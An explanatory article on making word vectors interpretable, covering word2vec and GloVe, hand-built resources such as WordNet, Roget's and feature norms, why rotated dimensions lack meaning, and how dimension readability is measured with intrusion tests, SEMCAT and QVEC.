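# Making word vectors interpretable with hand-built taxonomies, dictionaries and feature lists

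## Word vectors, and the taxonomies, dictionaries and feature lists made by hand

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers that represents a word. Programs learn these lists from large collections of text by tracking which words occur near each other. Words with similar meanings end up with similar lists, so a program that has learned something about "spinach" can apply some of it to "chard". Search engines and text classifiers have long used word vectors, and large language models still begin by turning each piece of their input into a vector.

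A typical word vector has 300 dimensions, and nobody can say what the 57th represents about a raven. People have long written down what words mean in forms that anyone can read. Taxonomies classify the raven as a bird, dictionaries define it, and psychologists have asked volunteers to list what they know about it. A family of methods is designed to connect these resources to word vectors, so that the numbers learned from text have meanings that someone can state and check.

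### Counting the neighbours

Word vectors rest on the distributional hypothesis that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Linguists such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth formulated it in the 1950s. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with "ongchoi" (water spinach), a word few English speakers know. Someone who reads that ongchoi tastes good with garlic, goes well over rice and has leaves that suit salty sauces will guess that it is a leafy green, because "spinach" and "chard" appear near the same words.

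A program can make the same guess by counting. It takes a window of, say, four words on either side of each occurrence of "cherry" and tallies every word inside it. Doing this for the whole vocabulary gives a co-occurrence table. Here is a corner of one, with counts that Jurafsky and Martin give for Wikipedia:

| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 9 | 442 | 25 |
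| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1,670 | 1,683 | 85 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3,325 | 3,982 | 378 | 5 | 13 |

Each row is a vector. The full table has a column for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000, and the vectors are sparse, meaning most cells hold zero, because most words never occur near each other. The vectors are also readable, since every dimension is a context word. The fourth number in the cherry row is the number of times "pie" occurred nearby, and that column helps explain why the cherry and strawberry vectors are similar.

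To compare two rows, researchers mostly use the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The dot product v · w multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the results. It is large when both words have high counts in the same columns. Common words have high counts in nearly every column, which tends to make their dot products large, so the formula divides by the lengths |v| and |w|. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

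With only the columns pie, data and computer, the vectors for "digital" and "information" are (5, 1683, 1670) and (5, 3982, 3325). Their dot product is 12,254,481 and their lengths are about 2,371 and 5,188, so their cosine is 0.996. For "cherry" and "information" it is 0.018. The columns come from a textbook example chosen for teaching, and a full table would give a less tidy contrast. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 means that they are at right angles, and −1 means that they point in opposite directions, which vectors of raw counts can't do because counts are never negative.

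### Squeezing the counts into 300 numbers

Few people use raw count tables now. In 2013 Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, a program that learns short vectors directly. Its best-known procedure, skip-gram with negative sampling, trains the vectors on a guessing task.

Every word starts with two vectors of random numbers, one for its role as the target and one for its role as a neighbour. The program then reads through the text. When it meets "apricot jam" it treats (apricot, jam) as a true pair, and it draws a few random words, perhaps "Tolstoy" and "matrix", to make false pairs with apricot. It estimates the probability that a word with neighbour vector c really occurs near a target with vector w as

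P = 1 / (1 + e^(−c · w))

which is close to 1 when the dot product is large and close to 0 when it is very negative. After each guess the program adjusts the numbers slightly, to raise P for jam and lower it for Tolstoy and matrix. At the end the researcher throws the guessing game away and keeps the vectors. Apricot and peach finish close together because the same neighbours have pulled on both. Word2vec never builds a table of counts, but Jurafsky and Martin point to a result by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg that its training amounts to fitting a reweighted version of one.

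GloVe (Global Vectors) is built explicitly from a table of co-occurrence counts. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) argued that meaning shows up best in ratios of co-occurrence probabilities. In a corpus of 6 billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam". For "gas" the ratio was 0.085. For "water", which goes with both, it was 1.36, and for "fashion", which goes with neither, 0.96. The ratio is far from 1 only for the words that distinguish ice from steam.

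A logarithm turns a ratio into a difference, and vectors are easy to subtract. GloVe therefore looks for vectors whose dot products match the logarithms of the counts, by making this sum as small as possible:

J = Σᵢⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) (wᵢ · w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

- Xᵢⱼ is the number of times word j occurs in the context of word i. The sum runs over all pairs of words in the vocabulary.
- wᵢ is the vector of word i as a target, and w̃ⱼ the vector of word j as a context word. These are what the training learns.
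- bᵢ and b̃ⱼ are single numbers, one per word, that soak up how common each word is, so that the vectors don't have to.
- The squared bracket is the error for one pair, the gap between the model's figure and the logarithm of the real count.
- f decides how much each error matters. It equals (X/100)^0.75 for counts below 100 and 1 from there upwards.

The weighting gives a pair that occurs once a weight of about 0.03, so chance co-occurrences have little effect on the fit. A pair that occurs 400 times gets no more weight than one that occurs 100 times. Empty cells, which make up 75 to 95 per cent of the table, get a weight of zero and drop out. If the fit were perfect, the ice vector minus the steam vector would have a dot product of about 2.2 with the context vector for "solid" and about −2.5 with the one for "gas", which are the logarithms of the two ratios above.

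Researchers at Stanford still maintain GloVe. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained new vectors on 11.9 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks) from Wikipedia and newswire, with a window of ten words, partly because the main 2014 set had no entry for "covid". The new vocabulary has 1,291,146 words, so 300 numbers replace a row of co-occurrence counts that would have needed about 1.3 million columns. These vectors are dense, meaning that almost none of their numbers are zero, and static, meaning that a word has the same vector in every sentence. Language models compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word, which handles ambiguous words far better. Carlson and colleagues think static vectors are still useful where data or computing power is scarce, and in work on interpretability.

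Jurafsky and Martin say that the short vectors beat the long ones at practically every language task, for reasons that are only partly understood. But unlike the columns of the long vectors, the positions in a 300-number vector don't correspond to particular words such as "pie".

### What people have written down about words

The largest hand-built resource in this field is WordNet, which the psychologist George Miller and his group began at Princeton in 1985. *WordNet* (Miller, 1995) describes it as a database that links English words to sets of synonyms, called synsets, and links synsets to one another through semantic relations. Each synset stands for one concept. The most important relation for nouns links a synset to its hypernym, the more general term that includes it. "Raven" shares a synset with its Latin name, Corvus corax, and its chain of hypernyms runs through corvine bird, oscine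 bird, passerine, bird, vertebrate and animal up to "entity", the root of all nouns. WordNet puts the verb "to raven", meaning to eat greedily, in a different synset with "devour", whereas a static vector represents both the bird and the verb with the same 300 numbers.

Version 3.0 of Princeton's WordNet has 117,659 synsets, 82,115 of them for nouns, according to its *wnstats* page. Princeton has stopped developing it, and volunteers continue it as Open English Wordnet, whose 2025 edition has 135,969 words in 107,519 synsets. The synset count is smaller because the editors moved proper nouns into a separate resource, according to Open English Wordnet's *Downloads* page. With a curated selection of names put back, the edition has 161,875 words and 120,564 synsets.

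Peter Mark Roget published his thesaurus in 1852 and arranged its words by the ideas they express. According to *Roget's Thesaurus as a Lexical Resource for Natural Language Processing* (Jarmasz, 2003), the first edition had six classes, including Space and Volition, divided into sections and then into almost 1,000 heads. The hierarchy has hardly changed since. Jarmasz and Szpakowicz (2012), in *Roget's Thesaurus*, converted the 1987 Penguin edition into a form that programs can use and counted 8 classes, 39 sections and 990 heads, which divide further into paragraphs and then into 59,927 small groups of near-synonyms. The term "thesaurus category" usually refers to a head.

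Roget's Thesaurus does not label the links between words. An editor grouped words that seemed to belong together, and the reader has to work out why. In the 1911 edition, "raven" appears under the head "Blackness" with jet, ink, ebony and coal. Following WordNet's hypernyms up from "raven" would never lead to blackness.

Jarmasz and Szpakowicz measured this kind of difference on the word "decrement". Its noun paragraph in Roget's has 36 words and phrases, including rebate, leak, penalty and toll. WordNet contains 35 of the 36, but only 6 of them lie within one link of "decrement". The two resources hold much the same words here but organise them quite differently, so a vector tied to Roget's will have a different interpretation from one tied to WordNet.

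BabelNet, which Roberto Navigli and Simone Paolo Ponzetto introduced in 2010, extends the synset to many languages. Its synset for the raven groups the English word "raven" with the German "Kolkrabe" and the French "grand corbeau". BabelNet is only indirectly hand-built, because people wrote the WordNet and Wikipedia entries it combines, but a program matched them and machine translation filled some of the gaps.

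An ordinary dictionary explains each word in a sentence instead of placing it in a tree. The definition of "raven" might be "a large black bird of the crow family", which names a general kind (bird) and then what distinguishes ravens from other birds. A reader can follow this easily, but a program has to extract these parts from the sentence. It also soon encounters circular definitions, since the words in a definition need definitions too.

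Feature norms come from psychology laboratories rather than from lexicographers. Chronis, Mahowald and Erk (2023), in *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions*, compare the three sets that researchers use most often with word vectors:

- Ken McRae and colleagues (2005) asked people to list the defining properties of 541 concrete nouns and ended up with 2,526 features. For "brush", people named "has bristles" and "used on hair".
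- Erin Buchanan and colleagues (2019) extended the approach to more than 4,400 words, abstract ones and verbs included, with 3,981 features. They broke the answers into single words, so that "found in kitchens" became "found" and "kitchen".
- Jeffrey Binder and colleagues (2016) chose 65 features in advance, guided by what is known about regions of the brain, and had people rate how relevant each was to 535 words. "Song" might score high on Audition and lower on Vision.

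In the McRae and Buchanan tables, each cell gives the number of people who named that feature, and most cells are zero. A row for "raven" would have high counts for features like "is black" and "flies". A zero means only that nobody mentioned the feature, which may still be true. Cats have teeth, yet "has teeth" is missing from the McRae entry for "cat", presumably because nobody thought it worth saying. Binder's ratings avoid this problem because raters had to consider every feature for every word. However, the 65 scales are broad, so they can place a raven among things that one sees and hears but would probably not separate it well from a crow.

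### Readable dimensions and readable similarities

Researchers often call the link between a vector and one of these resources "grounding". In philosophy and cognitive science, that word usually means contact with the world through perception and action. Here it means only that some part of the vector corresponds to an entry that people wrote, such as one in WordNet, and it doesn't involve any perception of what the word refers to.

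Linking word vectors to hand-built resources can serve two aims. One is to give meaning to the dimensions. If position 57 stood for "bird" or for Roget's head "Blackness", a person could read the raven's vector entry by entry, much like a row in the old count tables, but with concepts in place of context words.

The other aim is to explain similarities. A cosine measures the closeness of two words as a single number, without identifying how they are related. Stanford NLP, which developed GloVe, lists the nearest neighbours of "frog" in one set of vectors as frogs, toad, litoria, leptodactylidae, rana, lizard and eleutherodactylus. That list mixes a plural, a close relative, several scientific names for groups of frogs, and a reptile.

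Training settings also affect what closeness between word vectors means. Jurafsky and Martin cite an experiment by Levy and Goldberg in which the words closest to "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books, were other fictional schools when the window was two words on each side. With a window of five, they were Dumbledore, Malfoy and other words from the same books. The wider window changed the meaning of "close" from "same kind of thing" to "same subject". A taxonomy can settle which of these a distance should express, for instance by requiring that "raven" lie nearer to "crow" than to "Edgar Allan Poe". Meeting that requirement would not make an individual position in the vector, such as position 57, any easier to interpret.

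## Why one dimension of a dense word vector has no readable meaning

In both word2vec and GloVe, how well the vectors fit the text depends on the dot products between target vectors and neighbour vectors. Neither formula has a term for a single coordinate. Changing the coordinates without changing any of these dot products therefore leaves the fit exactly the same.

### Turning the axes

Rotation is an operation of this kind. Suppose that training has produced a target vector (1, 0) and a neighbour vector (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Turning both by 45 degrees gives (0.707, 0.707) and (−0.141, 0.990), whose dot product is

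0.707 × (−0.141) + 0.707 × 0.990 = 0.6

All four coordinates have changed, and one has become negative. The rotation changes nothing that the training measures, but any earlier interpretation of the first dimension no longer applies. The same is true in 300 dimensions, where specifying a rotation takes 44,850 independent angles.

Rotation also preserves the cosines between words, so every word keeps its nearest neighbours. Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, points out that any invertible transformation of the word vectors preserves the fit, provided that a matching one on the neighbour vectors cancels it. For example, doubling the first coordinate of every word vector and halving that of every neighbour vector changes none of the dot products between the two sets. But it can change the cosine between two word vectors. If they are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8),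 they become (2, 0) and (1.2, 0.8), and their cosine rises from 0.6 to 0.83. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, conclude that two solutions with the same fit can get different scores on tests of word similarity, so one set of vectors may seem better than another partly because of which solution the training happened to reach.

*Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) describes how to remove this freedom in skip-gram by fixing the neighbour vectors of as many words as there are dimensions and learning the rest. If each fixed vector has a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere, a word's value at position 57 is its dot product with the 57th fixed neighbour, which might be "pie". Each dimension would then be something like a column of the old count table. However, this would generally stretch the space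 as well as rotate it, and so change the cosines. Ordinary word2vec and GloVe don't fix any vectors in this way.

### What the training procedure adds

The rotation argument covers only how well the vectors fit the data. A training run's random starting numbers and its update rule also influence which of the equivalent solutions it reaches. In plain gradient descent, rotating the starting vectors rotates every later step by the same amount, so no axis is special. Adam, a very common alternative, sets a separate step size for each coordinate using the square of that coordinate's gradient. The order of squaring and rotating changes the answer, so Adam's result depends on how the axes are oriented.

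Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested this on transformers, the networks behind large language models. Two copies started out computing the same function, though some of their internal weights differed by a rotation. They stayed equivalent when trained with gradient descent, but with Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the weight products that should have matched were 56 per cent apart. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that some coordinates inside transformers are special when theory suggests they should be arbitrary, and provisionally attributed this to Adam. GloVe is usually trained with AdaGrad, which, like Adam, scales each coordinate separately.

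The axes of a trained set of vectors are therefore not purely random. But an axis that results from numerical properties of the training rule need not match anything a person would name, and it may not reappear in the next run. Zobnin trained two models with the same settings on Russian Wikipedia and listed the 50 highest and 50 lowest words on every dimension. The lists overlapped far less between the two models on the raw dimensions than after he rotated both models to a standard set of axes. The two models had learned much the same arrangement of words, but with different axes.

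### Looking for 110 categories in 300 dimensions

An arbitrary axis can still roughly match a group of words that people recognise. To find out how often this happens, Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017) built a dataset of such groups, called SEMCAT, for *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*. They started with 168 word lists from an educational website and removed those not based on meaning, such as lists of a single part of speech, along with some very specific ones. They kept only words among the 50,000 most frequent in Wikipedia. SEMCAT has 6,559 different words in 110 categories, with an average of 91 words per category.

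They then trained 300-dimensional GloVe vectors on Wikipedia and compared each category with the rest of the vocabulary on each dimension, which makes 33,000 comparisons. A category's average value is by itself a poor guide to whether a dimension carries information about that category. Words for jobs averaged 0.38 on dimension 221, but the whole vocabulary averaged 0.37. On dimension 57, words for jobs averaged 0.44 and the vocabulary averaged −0.05, so in this training run that dimension did carry some information about jobs.

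Averages can also miss a difference. A category may have an ordinary average while its words bunch together unusually tightly. Şenel and colleagues therefore used the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. For two bell curves it is

D = ¼ ln[ ¼ (σₚ²/σ_q² + σ_q²/σₚ² + 2) ] + ¼ (μₚ − μ_q)² / (σₚ² + σ_q²)

- μₚ and σₚ are the mean and standard deviation of the category's words on one dimension.
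- μ_q and σ_q are the same figures for all other words.
- The logarithm term grows as the two spreads become more different, and is zero when they are equal.
- The last term grows as the two means move apart.

The paper's example is the "car" category on dimension 133. Its words have a mean of −0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.15, against −0.04 and 0.35 for the vocabulary. The variances are 0.0225 and 0.1225, so the two ratios between them are 0.184 and 5.444. The difference in spread contributes ¼ ln((0.184 + 5.444 + 2) / 4), or 0.161, to the distance, and the difference in means contributes ¼ × 0.0016 / 0.145, or 0.003. The distance is therefore 0.164, nearly all of it from the difference in spread. The largest distance in the study was 0.63.

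This example shows that a dimension can carry information without being readable. Car words cluster near the middle of dimension 133, where most other words are too. A value of 0.6 is evidence that a word is not a kind of car, but a value of −0.08 is very weak evidence either way. Someone interpreting the dimension from its highest and lowest words would probably never think of cars.

A few dimensions were fairly clean, such as dimension 2, which mainly separated the "sciences" category (fields such as botany and linguistics). Dimension 45 was linked to housing, rooms and sciences, which have no obvious common idea, and dimension 6 was weakly linked to a great many categories. Most of the information about mathematics was in a few dimensions, while information about animals and tools was spread over many. On an interpretability score based on the extreme words of each dimension, GloVe scored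 only slightly higher than random numbers.

Some of the scatter comes from the measure itself. The "metals" category had the highest total strength across all dimensions, which Şenel and colleagues attribute to its few, tightly clustered words. A tight cluster is narrow in almost any direction, so it will score on most axes however they are rotated. They also repeated the training with different random seeds and found nearly the same decomposition, apart from the order of the dimensions. This is compatible with the rotation argument, because the similarities they report are in the number of peaks and the total strength of each category, which could match even if no individual dimension reappeared.

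### Several meanings and two kinds of closeness

Finding better axes would not solve everything, because training also combines things that a reader would want to keep apart. One of them is polysemy, where a single word form has several meanings, as "raven" does. A tie can be an article of clothing or a drawn match. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argue that the word's one vector is close to a weighted sum:

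v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(tie, clothing) + α₂ v(tie, match) + …

Under a mathematical model of how text arises, a word's vector is an average of the vectors its senses would have had, weighted by each sense's share of the word's uses in the corpus. Suppose three quarters of a word's uses were about clothing and the rest had a second sense. If the clothing sense would have had the value 0.8 on some dimension and the second sense −0.4, the word's value would be 0.75 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.5, which describes neither sense.

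Arora and colleagues tested whether an ambiguous word's vector is a weighted sum of the vectors for its senses by making artificial ambiguous words. They picked random pairs of words, replaced both members of each pair with one invented word throughout the text, and compared its vector with the weighted sum of the two originals. For GloVe, the average cosine similarity between the two was 0.91 with 1,000 pairs and 0.77 with 30,000. The weighted sum is therefore a good approximation, but not exact.

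Some of these mixtures are easy to prevent. Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*, labelled every word in 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia text with its part of speech before training, so that the noun "run" and the verb "run" got separate vectors. With 100 dimensions and a window of one word, this raised the correlation between the vectors' cosines and human ratings of verb similarity from 0.270 to 0.303. Averaging each word's vectors lost most of the gain. Scores on a similar test for nouns hardly changed. The labels would also separate the bird "raven" from the verb "to raven", but they can't separate the clothing and sporting senses of "tie", because both are nouns.

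Training also mixes two kinds of closeness, as the Hogwarts example showed. "Car" and "lorry" are similar, while "car" and "road" are merely associated. Both pairs share neighbours in text, so both end up close, and a dimension on which "car" has a high value may also have high values for "lorry", "road" or both. Changing the window size shifts the balance but doesn't remove the mixture. In Xue and colleagues' unlabelled vectors, widening the window from one word to five changed the results only slightly. The correlation with noun ratings on SimLex-999, which measures similarity, fell from 0.427 to 0.393, while the correlation with ratings on MEN, which measures relatedness more broadly, rose from 0.724 to 0.744.

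Categories made by people are also inconsistent in how they group words. SEMCAT has a "sciences" category that lists kinds of science, and a separate "science" category that includes related words such as "atom", "laboratory" and "microscope".

### Better dimensions, still without names

Several methods look for more readable dimensions using only the vectors or the text. Researchers call them unsupervised because no person supplies the categories.

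Sparse coding rewrites each dense vector as a combination of a few directions chosen from a large stock. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, minimised

Σᵢ ( |xᵢ − D aᵢ|² + λ‖aᵢ‖₁ ) + τ|D|²

Here xᵢ is the original vector of word i, D is the set of directions, and aᵢ is the new vector, which gives the weight of each direction in reconstructing xᵢ. The first term penalises errors in that reconstruction. The second adds up the absolute values in aᵢ, which pushes most of them to zero, and the last keeps the entries of D small. For GloVe, this turned 300-dimensional vectors into 3,000-dimensional ones with 91 per cent of their entries at zero.

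The penalty on absolute values gives the axes a special status. The absolute values in (1, 0) add up to 1. After the 45-degree turn, the vector is (0.707, 0.707) and they add up to 1.41, so a rotation that made no difference before now increases the penalty. Disallowing negative numbers has a similar effect, since it would rule out the −0.141 in the other rotated vector.

When Faruqui and colleagues asked people to pick the odd word out among the top words of a dimension, they were right 57 per cent of the time for the dense vectors and 71 per cent for the sparse ones. The top words of one dense dimension were "combat, guard, honor, bow, trim, naval", while those of one sparse dimension included "fracture, breathing, wound, tissue, relief". The sparse vectors also did better on average at the standard language tasks.

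Non-negative factorisation approximates a table of co-occurrence statistics as the product of two smaller tables, with no negative entries allowed in the word vectors. Brian Murphy and colleagues combined it with sparsity in 2012. In *Sparser is better*, Guillot, Prouteau and Dugué (2023) summarise the reasoning. They explain that a large vocabulary covers so many topics that it needs many features, but each word needs only a few, and that people don't describe things by listing what they lack, such as by defining a raven as something that is not a vegetable.

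Guillot and colleagues also compared word2vec with SINr, a method that groups words by their links in a co-occurrence network and uses each group as a dimension. In their word2vec vectors, "insulin", "mint" and "oxygen" all had the same strongest dimension, and its top words were "scalar, tablespoon, vesicular, dystrophy". In SINr, the top words of the three strongest dimensions for "mint" began with "tbsp, oregano", "Gibson, gigged" and "minted, minting". Those look like cookery, guitars (presumably in mint condition) and coins, so here SINr has separated several uses of one word. However, its correlation with human ratings on MEN was lower, at 0.66 against 0.72 for word2vec.

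Rotation methods keep the number of dimensions and look for a better angle. Zobnin scored dimension k by adding up, over all pairs of words i and j,

Wᵢₖ Wⱼₖ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)

where Wᵢₖ is word i's value on that dimension. The score is high when similar words have similar values there. But summing it over all dimensions turns Wᵢₖ Wⱼₖ into the dot product Wᵢ · Wⱼ, so the total is just the sum of all the squared dot products, and rotation changes none of them. For two word vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the dimensions score 2.08 and 0.64. After the 45-degree turn they score 0.40 and 2.32. The best possible angle gives 2.56 and 0.16. The total is 2.72 every time, so one dimension can become more readable only at the expense of the other.

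That result holds for this one measure, which Şenel and colleagues criticise because it is computed from the vectors themselves and may not agree with human judgement. Someone who reads only the top words of each dimension might well prefer one angle to another overall. *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability* (Park et al., 2017) reports that its rotated vectors were more interpretable than both the originals and Faruqui and colleagues' sparse vectors.

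Independent component analysis goes a little further than rotation. Engineers developed it to separate voices recorded in the same room. It first rescales the data to equalise the variance in every direction, then searches for the directions in which the values look least like a bell curve, because mixtures of many signals tend to look like one. Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, applied it to 512-dimensional word2vec vectors. People found the odd word out in 42 per cent of cases with the independent components, against 31 per cent with the original dimensions and 20 per cent by guessing. The highest achievable score was probably near 50 per cent, because Musil and Mareček tested both ends of every dimension and usually only one end meant anything.

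In vectors trained on fiction, the top words for one component were "rumble, booming, roar", and those for another were "cats, predators, rats". When the two values for each word were multiplied, the top words were "growl, barking, purr". This is strong evidence that the components stand for something like sound and animals, but Musil and Mareček had to read the words and supply those names themselves. In vectors trained mostly on news, one component stood for the surnames of famous people called David, a category that a thesaurus editor would be unlikely to include.

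All these methods produce dimensions without names, which have to be added afterwards. Arora and colleagues' version of sparse coding produced about 2,000 "discourse atoms", each a direction with a list of nearby words. In *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features*, Musil and Mareček (2024) extracted 512 components from the language model Llama 3 and asked another model, GPT-4o, to name each one from 30 of its top words, preferably with a single word. Some of the names were too general, such as "Names" for a group of female names. The order and signs of the components are arbitrary, so a label for component 63 in one run can't simply be reused for component 63 in the next.

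Current work has the same gap. Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a longer one made mostly of zeros, are now a popular way to look for readable features inside language models. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) connects them to the problem of single neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts. In *ISBC*, Iacus and Qi (2026) compress document vectors into a small set of yes-or-no dimensions without a taxonomy, then inspect the documents to find out what the dimensions mean. On documents from several collections, the most common patterns mostly identified which collection a document came from.

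## How the readability of a dimension is measured

A dimension's top words are an unreliable guide to whether it has a meaning. The list "rumble, booming, roar" suggests sound, but a reader who looks for a common theme can find one in many lists. Printing only the five best dimensions out of 300 also gives no information about the other 295. Researchers have therefore devised measures on which a meaningless dimension can score poorly.

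### Spotting the intruder

The word intrusion test comes from work on topic models, programs that find themes, or topics, in a collection of documents and represent each one as a list of words with probabilities. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), complained that most papers on these models displayed a few topics or just asserted that they made sense. They took the five most probable words of a topic and added an intruder, a word with a low probability in that topic and a high one in another. This made the intruder unlikely to belong to the topic, but common enough that people wouldn't pick it just for being rare. Eight paid workers saw the six words in random order and chose the one that didn't fit.

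When asked which word doesn't belong in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people pick "apple", but with "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire" they can only guess. A topic's score is the share of judges who find the intruder, the word added from outside the topic. One topic contained "committee, legislation, proposal, republican, taxis", and seven of the eight judges chose "taxis", which the model had placed in the topic. At most one judge found the real intruder, so the topic scored 0.125 or less.

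The topic model that was generally best at predicting unseen text scored worst with the judges. Chang and colleagues suggest that the test may partly explain this. That model learns which topics go together, so the intruder may have come from a closely related topic.

Brian Murphy and colleagues applied the test to word vectors in 2012, with dimensions in place of topics. Faruqui and colleagues followed them with a five-word version:

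1. Rank the vocabulary by its values on one dimension and take the top four words.
2. Pick an intruder from the bottom half of that ranking which is also in the top 10 per cent on some other dimension.
3. Shuffle the five words and show them to several judges, here three.

One of the questions Faruqui and colleagues used was "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", where the intruder is "identity". A judge who guesses will be right 20 per cent of the time. If judges always succeed on readable dimensions and guess on the rest, the expected score is r + (1 − r)/5, where r is the share of dimensions that are readable. On that assumption, their score of 57 per cent for dense vectors means that about 46 per cent of the dimensions were readable, and their 71 per cent for sparse vectors means that about 64 per cent were.

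Those figures cover only the 25 dimensions with the most variation in each set of vectors. In *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*, Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018) tested all 300 dimensions of a GloVe model on five people, who averaged 85 correct answers, or 28 per cent. By the same formula, about a tenth of the dimensions were readable. Intrusion scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

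The judges also disagree, and sometimes they agree on a wrong answer. In Musil and Mareček's 1,024 tests of word2vec dimensions, the judges all chose the true intruder 90 times and the same wrong word 120 times, so they were often seeing a pattern other than the one in the vectors. For independent components the figures were 190 and 82. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) also recorded when annotators saw no consistent theme. This happened in 19 per cent of cases for SPINE, a method that uses a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 per cent for SINr. At least two of the three annotators agreed in only 58 per cent of cases for SPINE and 55 per cent for SINr.

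The choice of words affects how hard the test is. Chang and colleagues removed proper nouns because early trials required too much encyclopedic knowledge. Someone who doesn't follow the news would probably fail on the component for famous people called David, however coherent it is. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) chose intruders about as frequent as the top words, so that judges couldn't spot them by frequency. They recruited philosophy students to judge topics from philosophy of science journals, and concluded that test designers in a specialised field should also consider how close in meaning the intruder is to the other words.

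*Word Equations* (2020) describes a variant of the test for labelled dimensions. Some judges saw only the words "beetle, insect, devote, bee, ants", while others also saw the dimension's label, "ant", as a hint. Comparing the two groups can show whether the label helps.

### Counting category words

Every new set of vectors needs a new round of human judging, so researchers have looked for automatic substitutes. One is to measure how often a topic's top words occur together in text. Prouteau and colleagues found that such a coherence measure didn't always agree with their students' answers. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) keeps the intruder word but, instead of asking people to spot it, calculates how far the intruder's vector lies from those of the top words. This takes little effort, but like Zobnin's score it depends only on the vectors being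 tested.

Şenel and colleagues used SEMCAT, their collection of 110 word categories, to bring human judgement back in. They argued that people interpret a dimension by trying to group its most extreme words. If a dataset contained every group that people might form, a program could check whether the extreme words fall into one of them. For dimension i and category j, the score at the top end is

IS⁺ᵢⱼ = 100 × |Sⱼ ∩ Vᵢ⁺(λ nⱼ)| / nⱼ

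- Sⱼ is the set of words in the category, and nⱼ is how many there are.
- Vᵢ⁺(λ nⱼ) is the set of the λ × nⱼ words with the highest values on the dimension.
- λ sets how strict the test is. At 1, a category of 20 words must fill the top 20 places to score 100. At 5, its words may be anywhere in the top 100.

Suppose a category has 20 words and λ is 5. The program searches the top 5 × 20 = 100 words of the dimension and finds 13 of the 20, so the score is 100 × 13/20 = 65. It then searches the bottom 100 words and keeps the higher score. A dimension's score is its best result over all the categories, and the score for a whole set of vectors is the average over its dimensions.

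With λ at 5, GloVe scored 12.0 and random vectors 5.1. Vectors that Şenel and colleagues built from the SEMCAT categories scored 71.3. Random vectors score above zero because each dimension has 220 chances to match a category, one at each end for each of the 110 categories. In a category of 20 words, a single word that matches by luck is worth 5 points. More categories mean more chances, and GloVe's score rose from 8.4 with 30 categories to 12.0 with all 110, so scores are comparable only when they are based on the same list of categories.

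The 2018 paper added a second parameter, n_min, to allow for smaller groups within a category. A dimension that picks out birds, for example, might contain only a small part of a large animal category. The revised score is

IS⁺ᵢⱼ = max over n from n_min to nⱼ of 100 × |Sⱼ ∩ Vᵢ⁺(λ n)| / n

In the example above, suppose 4 of the 13 words were among the top 25. With n = 5, the program searches those 25 words and divides the 4 matches by 5, which gives a score of 80 instead of 65. The GloVe vectors in that paper scored 29.2 with n_min at 5 and 19.2 with n_min at 10, so a score is hard to interpret without both parameters. As printed, the formula can also give scores above 100. For example, ten category words among the top 25 would give 200.

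### Correlating dimensions with WordNet

QVEC, which Yulia Tsvetkov and colleagues introduced in 2015, compares whole dimensions with categories instead of looking only at extreme words. Tsvetkov, Faruqui and Dyer (2016), in *Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vector Representations*, explain how it works. It starts from SemCor, a collection of texts in which people marked words with their WordNet senses. WordNet sorts these senses into broad groups called supersenses, of which QVEC uses 26 for nouns and 15 for verbs. Each word gets a row with the share of its uses that fall under each supersense:

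| | animal | food | motion (verb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| fish | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| duck | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| chicken | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

The full table has 4,199 words. Each column is a scale with a known meaning, so a program can correlate it with a dimension of the learned vectors across all the words that the two have in common:

QVEC = max over A of Σᵢ Σⱼ r(xᵢ, sⱼ) aᵢⱼ

Here xᵢ is a dimension, sⱼ is a supersense column, and r is the Pearson correlation between them. The entry aᵢⱼ is 1 if the program pairs the two and 0 if it doesn't. Each dimension may be paired with at most one supersense, but several dimensions may share the same one, so the program matches each dimension with the supersense it correlates with most and adds up the correlations. The matching also gives each dimension a provisional label.

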